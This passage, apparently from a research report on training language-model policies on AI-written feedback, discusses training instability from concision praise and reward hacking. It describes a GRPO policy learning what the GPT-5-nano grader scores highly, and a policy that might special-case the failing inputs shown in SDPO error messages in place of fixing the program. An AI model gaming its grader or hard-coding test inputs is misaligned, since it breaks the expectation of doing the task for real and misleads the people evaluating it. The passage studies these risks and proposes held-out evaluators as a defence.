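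The experiment with GPT-5-nano's comments gave mixed evidence. When the favorable comments included praise for being concise, the policy's answers got shorter and shorter and training became unstable. The researchers attribute this to a loop in which short answers earned praise and training on that praise made the answers even shorter. They had to remove comments about length. However, GPT-5-nano gave the policy trained with GRPO higher scores than the feedback-conditional policy, although the two were about equally accurate. This suggests that training directly on the scores taught the GRPO policy more about what GPT-5-nano scores highly, although clearer writing could also explain some of the difference.

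The error messages in SDPO's feedback can include the exact input on which a program failed, so a policy could learn to handle that input as a special case instead of fixing the program. Such a policy would probably still fail, because half the tests in the final score never supplied feedback. Developers who train on comments can similarly keep one evaluator out of training and use it only to check the results.
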